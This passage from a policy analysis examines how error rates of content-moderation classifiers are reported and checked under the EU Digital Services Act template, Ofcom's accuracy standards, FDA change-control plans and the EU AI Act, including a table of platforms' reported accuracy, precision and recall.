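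The paper connects precision and recall to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Each wrongly removed post interferes with someone's freedom of expression, so the paper uses precision to show how well a platform respects that freedom. Recall reflects missed posts, each of which may leave discriminatory content online. The Charter also protects the freedom to conduct a business, so the law can't demand unlimited labelling, which is why much of the paper's work is on cheaper sampling.

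The draft reporting template called only for an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate". The final version, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), requires companies to report accuracy, precision and recall for each type of moderation system and to describe how they calculated them. Companies still have a lot of freedom, because the instructions don't call for a sample size or a confidence interval and include the false positive rate only in a list of optional examples. But Davy's claim in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that the regulation did not touch on the definitions of metrics is too strong.

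The instructions also call for these measures "for automatically removed content". Taken literally, this would make recall always 100% and accuracy equal to precision, because a set of removed posts contains no missed ones. To report meaningful recall and accuracy, a company has to include posts it did not remove, and the instructions don't specify which ones.

#### What the first reports contain

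The largest platforms first used the template for the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms Under the Digital Services Act*, collected the figures from eight of them. The figures come without a common denominator, but it is possible to work out roughly what each platform must have measured. If accuracy A, precision P and recall R all come from one sample, the share of violating items in that sample is

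(1 − A) / (1 − 2R + R/P).

The numerator is the share of items the system got wrong. The denominator is the number of mistakes per violating item, which is 1 − R misses plus R/P − R wrong removals.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
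| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.70% | 96.27% | 99.96% | 59% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |

The last column is calculated from the platforms' reported figures, not published by them. It treats the 100% accuracy that Facebook and Instagram report as rounded, because both also report missing some violations.

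It is implausible that 96% of TikTok's videos break its rules, so if the three figures do belong together, TikTok probably tested its system on posts that had already been flagged. Recall on such a sample leaves out violations that were never flagged, which matter most for false negatives.

Snapchat's figures can't all come from one sample. At the precision and recall Snapchat reports, a system given 100 violating items would catch 95, miss five and wrongly remove about six harmless ones. Even if the sample contained no other harmless items, accuracy would be about 90%, well above the reported 84%. Snapchat may have averaged over several systems or used different samples for different measures.

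YouTube's recall on user content may look very poor because it was measured on a sample of all content rather than only flagged posts. The implied violating share of 1.1% is what a random sample of all content might contain. A system that removed nothing would also have had an accuracy of 98.92% on that sample, which supports Wei and colleagues' objection to accuracy as a measure. A platform that tests only on flagged posts will tend to look better than one that tests on everything, and the template does little to discourage testing only on flagged posts.

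The same row also shows a weakness in their proposal. About one in seven of YouTube's automatic removals was wrong, yet the false positive rate works out to only about three in a million. Since precision also falls when abuse becomes rarer, a regulator needs the false positive rate too to tell whether a product change made the classifier worse for harmless users.

The comparison by Trujillo and colleagues gives no margin of error for any of these percentages. A precision of 96% could be based on 100 removals or 10,000. The exact upper bound on the share of wrong removals is about 9% with 4 mistakes in 100, but about 4.3% with 400 in 10,000. A platform could report such a margin, as Wei and colleagues did for their keyword filter, which had an estimated recall of 33% with an interval from 28.9% to 37.9%.

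The language figures should be the most useful for a developer launching in a new country, but only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages. X covered seven, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke their figures down by country instead. Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of content.

#### After a product change

A platform must report on fixed dates, even if it launches a product between them. Suppose the developer in the running example had to report its false positive rate this way and launched file uploads on 1 October. The rate would be 0.57% for the first three months of the half-year and 1.2% for the last three. If traffic were steady, the average would be about 0.89%, which looks safely below 1%. The report would be due at the end of February, five months after the launch.

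The template requires companies to explain substantive changes to how they calculate or define their numbers. This would include a new sampling method or a new definition of a violation, but it might not include a new file type, which changes what people send without changing the method.

#### Can anyone check the figures?

Outsiders can compare the reports with a public database in which platforms must record each moderation decision. The eight platforms sent it about 630 million records in the second half of 2025. Trujillo and colleagues found that the two sources often differ even on simple counts. YouTube's report lists almost 30 million actions that the platform took on user content on its own initiative under its terms of service, while the database contains 170,000.

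The database can't be used to confirm an error rate. Its records describe decisions but don't include the posts themselves, so nobody can relabel the posts, and it has no records of posts that the platform failed to remove.

Appeals don't give a reliable error rate either. Davy reports that in one quarter of late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests that Meta was wrongly removing more posts. He doesn't estimate precision from this, because many people never appeal and some groups appeal more than others.

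For the largest platforms, the DSA also requires an independent audit every year. Zornetta (2026) describes these audits as one of the act's most significant responses to unverifiable disclosures. The recitals of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) give auditors much of the access they need for an independent check, including access to personal data, algorithmic systems and test environments. The platform may not influence the auditor's methods. A firm that has tested the platform's moderation system for internal purposes also risks its independence as an auditor.

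The weak point is the standard the auditor applies. Under the recitals, auditors should base their criteria on the platform's own benchmarks. If a platform meets a benchmark that the auditor thinks is poor, the conclusion is still "positive with comments". A platform whose benchmark was 90% accuracy could pass with the keyword filter that missed two thirds of toxic comments.

Auditors must also reach "reasonable assurance", which means high but not absolute confidence that they have not overlooked a misstatement. This is a professional judgment about the whole audit and doesn't correspond to a delta of 5%. An auditor can be reasonably sure that a platform reported its precision correctly even if no one has bounded the true value.

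### Ofcom's accuracy standards

The UK's scheme addresses error rates more directly. Under the Online Safety Act, the regulator Ofcom can order a service to use accredited technology that detects terrorism content or child sexual abuse material. Ofcom proposed accuracy standards in May 2026, and the UK government published the final *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September.

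Ofcom's May draft, *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 10* (2026), defines the false positive rate in the usual way but sets no limit on it. Instead, assessors grade the developer's evidence, giving each answer five points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, one if it has notable limitations and none if it is missing or misleading. A tool needs 80% of the available points for its performance metrics, at least 40% for every other objective and at least 60% overall.

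The grades therefore measure how well a developer has tested its tool more than how well the tool works. A thorough study that finds a false positive rate of 3% could earn more points than a cursory one that finds 0.5%. However, the developer also has to show that the results make the tool suitable for use.

Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annexes 8-9* (2026) lists the false positive rate as mandatory in its illustrative questions and asks for the rate's mean and variance. The question on this rate is one of five about performance metrics, so a developer with no marks on it and full marks on the other four would score exactly 80%. If the final questions followed this pattern, the scoring formula alone wouldn't stop that developer from passing. Ofcom could prevent this by making the question a separate condition for passing.

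To get full marks under the scheme, a developer has to show that its tool performs consistently on data unlike the training data and across languages and content formats. Ofcom also suggests studies lasting more than a year. A developer reapplying with a previously accredited tool would have to supply the tool's version history and a log of significant changes.

A change log would include a new tokenizer but could easily omit a new group of users. Under the draft, developers should monitor and report any decline in performance and have procedures for maintaining performance across updates. The draft contains no rule that ends an accreditation when the tool's inputs change.

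According to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026), Ofcom rejected mandatory independent testing. Under Ofcom's questions, however, a developer gets full marks on overall performance only if someone has independently verified the results. A developer that can do without those marks could still rely on its own tests.

### Rules for planned changes

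Medical device regulation comes closest to requiring re-certification after a change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to review a significant change to a device before the manufacturer can sell the new version. Under its guidance on predetermined change control plans, a manufacturer can ask the agency to review planned changes to an AI-enabled device along with the device itself.

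The plan describes each intended change, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test it, and assesses its benefits and risks. The test protocol includes the performance measures and the results needed to pass. If an updated version passes, the manufacturer can release it without another submission. A change outside the plan may need a new review.

A developer of a content classifier could borrow most of this. Before launching file uploads, it could write a plan to label 20,000 harmless messages from a random group of early users, allow at most 176 false positives, and delay the full launch if there are more. It could also state which uploads the plan covers, so that adding audio files later would require a new plan.

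The FDA's approach is harder to apply to content classifiers for three reasons. Its plans mainly concern changes the manufacturer makes to the device, whereas a classifier can stay the same while its users change. Abusers also adapt to a classifier's decisions in ways that no plan can fully describe in advance. Finally, the FDA can keep a device off the market, but no comparable agency approves most content classifiers before release. A developer could adopt such a plan voluntarily, but an outside body would need to enforce the result.

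The EU AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems. Wei and colleagues quote its requirement that these systems reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the act's requirements. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

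This definition would cover some product changes, but a gradual shift in users' messages is not obviously a modification of the system. The act's list of high-risk uses also does not include ordinary content moderation, and the high-risk duties do not yet apply.

Illinois SB 315 deals with audits, and California AB 1405 deals with a registry of auditors. An audit requirement or a registry will bring a classifier's error rate under review only if someone also specifies which rate the auditor should check and on which population. If an auditor just checks whether a developer followed its own safety plan, the auditor will review the false positive rate only if the plan sets a limit on it.
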